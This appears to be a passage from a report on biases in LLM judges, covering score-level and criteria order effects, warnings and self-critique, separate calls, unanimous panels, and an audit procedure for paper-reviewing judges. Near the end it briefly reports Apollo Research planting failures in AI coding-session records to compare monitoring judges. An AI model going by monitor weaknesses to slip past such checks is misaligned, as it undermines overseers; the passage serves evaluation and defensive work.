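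Exactly balancing the order of score levels seems to matter little for scoring with a rubric. Xu and colleagues found that six open judge models tended to choose scores at certain positions in the list of levels. They compared three ways of using ten calls per text: listing the levels in ten balanced orders, in ten random orders, or in the usual order every time. They averaged each text's ten scores and correlated the averages with human ratings of stories and summaries.

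The balanced orders did significantly better than the repeated order in eight of 12 comparisons, by 0.018 to 0.083, and never significantly worse. Balanced and random orders differed by at most 0.015, so an operator can just shuffle the levels. A few orders are enough, since three gave 70% of the improvement that ten did and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

Some of the improvement may come from averaging varied scores rather than from removing position bias. The judges ran at temperature zero, so ten repeats of one order gave nearly the same whole number each time. Ten different orders can give a fractional average, which can follow human ratings more closely even if the judge has no position bias. Raising the temperature had this effect on Qwen3.5 9B, whose correlation for stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31 while its position bias stayed the same. An operator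 who already averages varied runs may therefore gain less from shuffling.

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for the order of the criteria, with 12 calls per story and eight per summary. Balanced orders beat the repeated order in six of 12 cases, and random orders again did about as well as balanced ones. Shuffling the levels doesn't correct for the order of the criteria, so both should be shuffled when a judge scores several criteria at once.

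### Telling the judge to ignore order

A warning takes almost no extra computation, but it is unreliable. Xu and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order of the score levels, and 99% of the position preference remained. Asking the judges to check step by step left 92%. The most effective prompt change was adding a worked example at each end of the scale, which left 66%.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning on 500 pairs of chat answers. It also tested self-critique, in which the judge checks its first verdict for bias and then decides again, and an external critic. The critic was a smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect position bias and three other biases. The table shows each judge's position consistency.

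| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the smallest changes may be noise. The warning also described position bias only as a preference for the first answer, and included an instruction to reconsider whether the second might be better. That instruction would worsen the bias of a judge that already favours the second answer.

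Self-critique improved results in 20 of the paper's 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except position bias with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. It takes three calls, all using the same order. Asking once in each order takes only two calls and shows the operator which verdicts depend on the order.

Warnings worked better against misleading content than against position effects. When wrong answers contained invented citations, a warning raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. A similar warning might help a judge discount an author's boastful cover note, but Yin and colleagues didn't test that.

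### Separate calls and hidden scores

Giving each paper its own conversation removes any effect of the other papers and of the judge's earlier verdicts. However, it takes one call per paper instead of one per batch, and the judge can't compare papers. As described earlier, judges were worse at telling sound research designs from flawed ones when they scored each design alone.

To find the more common label among 2,000 items, a program can have a model label each item in a separate call and then add up the labels. The total is the same in any order, but this takes 2,000 calls instead of one. Better prompts haven't removed the need for separate calls. Chen and colleagues had models write their own instructions and then follow them, but like the instructions described earlier, this didn't consistently improve accuracy, and large gaps between orders remained. One model was still sensitive to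 order when allowed five times as much output.

A judge can also score each criterion in a separate call. A judge that scores only soundness can't be affected by where soundness comes in a list or by a score it has just given for originality. Six criteria then take six calls, and each prompt has to include the paper.

An operator can also hide earlier scores and reviews until the judge has recorded a first verdict. The first call contains only the paper and the criteria. A second call, in a new conversation, adds the earlier review, and the operator keeps both verdicts. The review can't influence the first verdict, so the operator can estimate its effect by comparing the two, after using repeated runs to measure how much verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same.

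No study described here has tested this procedure on paper reviews. In Ni's experiments, models that saw their own wrong answer again were much less likely to correct it, which suggests leaving the judge's first answer out of the second call if the review may contain a valid correction. Hiding the review from the first call doesn't show which verdict is right, and the first verdict is made without any real evidence the review contains.

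### The role before and after the paper

Stating the role and criteria both above and below the paper should combine the advantages of the two positions. OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 and the experiments with repeated prompts support this for other tasks, but nobody appears to have tested it with a critical role.

Repeating the role and criteria adds little to the prompt's length. If they take up 500 tokens and the paper 12,000, a second copy makes the prompt 4% longer, while repeating the whole prompt would double it. The main risk is that a repeated "strict reviewer" might act as emphasis and make the judge stricter without making it more accurate. Repeating only the criteria would avoid that risk.

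### Panels that must agree

Requiring repeated runs to agree can make a judge less strict. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, uses judges to flag unsafe or poor output, but most flags were false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how the company began to flag an output only if every run in a panel failed it. The company also chose a judge model for each type of check and softened the rubrics. After these changes, confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The judges still caught every case in a set of artificial, egregious failures.

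The arithmetic explains why a panel like this can miss subtler problems. The hypothetical neutral judge from earlier flags 60% of flawed papers and 20% of sound ones. If three independent runs must all flag a paper, the panel flags

- 0.6³ = 21.6% of flawed papers
- 0.2³ = 0.8% of sound papers

Discrimination (d') rises from 1.10 to 1.62, but the threshold (c) also rises, from +0.29 to +1.60, which makes the panel far more lenient. Real runs of one model are not independent, so both increases are smaller in practice. The panel still catches egregious failures because nearly every run flags them. MagicSchool's test set contained only such failures, so it can't show how many moderate ones the panels missed. The company also made three changes at once, so the panels may not account for most of the improvement.

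Repeating one prompt doesn't remove an order effect that all the runs share. An operator already paying for several runs can shuffle the order in each one at no extra cost. Using different models may also help. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety lab, planted failures in records of AI coding sessions and found that averaging scores from different models worked better than running one model repeatedly. Some models also scored more strictly than others, so replacing one model in a panel can change how strict the panel is.

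### Changing the model

A change to attention can make a pairwise judge's verdict independent of answer order. Tokens in each answer can attend to the question but not to the other answer, and position numbering starts from the same value in both answers. Each answer's vectors are then the same whichever comes first, so swapping them can't change the verdict. A bias toward the label "A" over "B" could remain.

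With this design, the model can't compare the two answers until it has processed both, and the small models that Ok and Lee tested were bad at leaving a comparison to the end. An existing model would also need retraining, because it was trained with an ordinary causal mask. Operators of commercial models can't make this change themselves.

Training can instead reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders. But consistency alone is a poor target, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the critic's training covered position bias, yet its feedback made all three judges less consistent, perhaps because it changed their verdicts in one order but not in the other.

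### A short audit

To test a model that reviews papers, an operator can give it 100 sound papers and a copy of each with one serious flaw added. None of these papers should have been used to write or adjust the prompt.

1. Run the usual prompt five times on every paper. The disagreement between runs is the baseline for everything else. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calls a judge's agreement with itself under identical settings its self-reliability.
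2. Reverse the order of the criteria and score levels, and run the judge five more times. For a pairwise judge, swap the two items.
3. Move the role from before the paper to after it, within the same message. Do the same with a neutral role for comparison.
4. Count how many flawed papers and how many sound ones the judge flags in each arrangement.
5. Report strictness (c) and discrimination (d') separately, each with a margin of error.

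The audit has five arrangements: the usual one, the reversed one, the critical role after the paper, the neutral role before the paper, and the neutral role after it. With 200 texts and five runs of each arrangement, it takes 5,000 calls. At the price of the AAAI reviews, under a dollar per paper, it would cost less than $5,000. For a single run of 200 texts, the standard error of a d' near 1.10 is about 0.19, so even this audit could miss a modest change in discrimination.

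Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google advises operators to score the same output repeatedly, compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and use several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models. An older Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, recommends adjusting the prompt until the judge's verdicts match human ones and then testing it on new inputs.

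The first part of the October guidance is the same as step 1 above. Google also warns that reversing two options can change a verdict, but in Lagonsin's account none of the three parts tests for this. Comparison with experts covers real flaws, which may be subtler than planted ones, but the experts can miss flaws too.

Correcting for chance solves part of the leniency problem. If 90% of outputs are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this kind, is

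κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is also 90% here, so κ is 0. But κ can't replace separate figures for strictness and discrimination. With equal numbers of flawed and sound papers, the hypothetical neutral and critical judges from earlier each agree with the truth 70% of the time, and chance agreement is 50%. Both therefore have a κ of 0.4, even though the critical judge flags twice as many sound papers.
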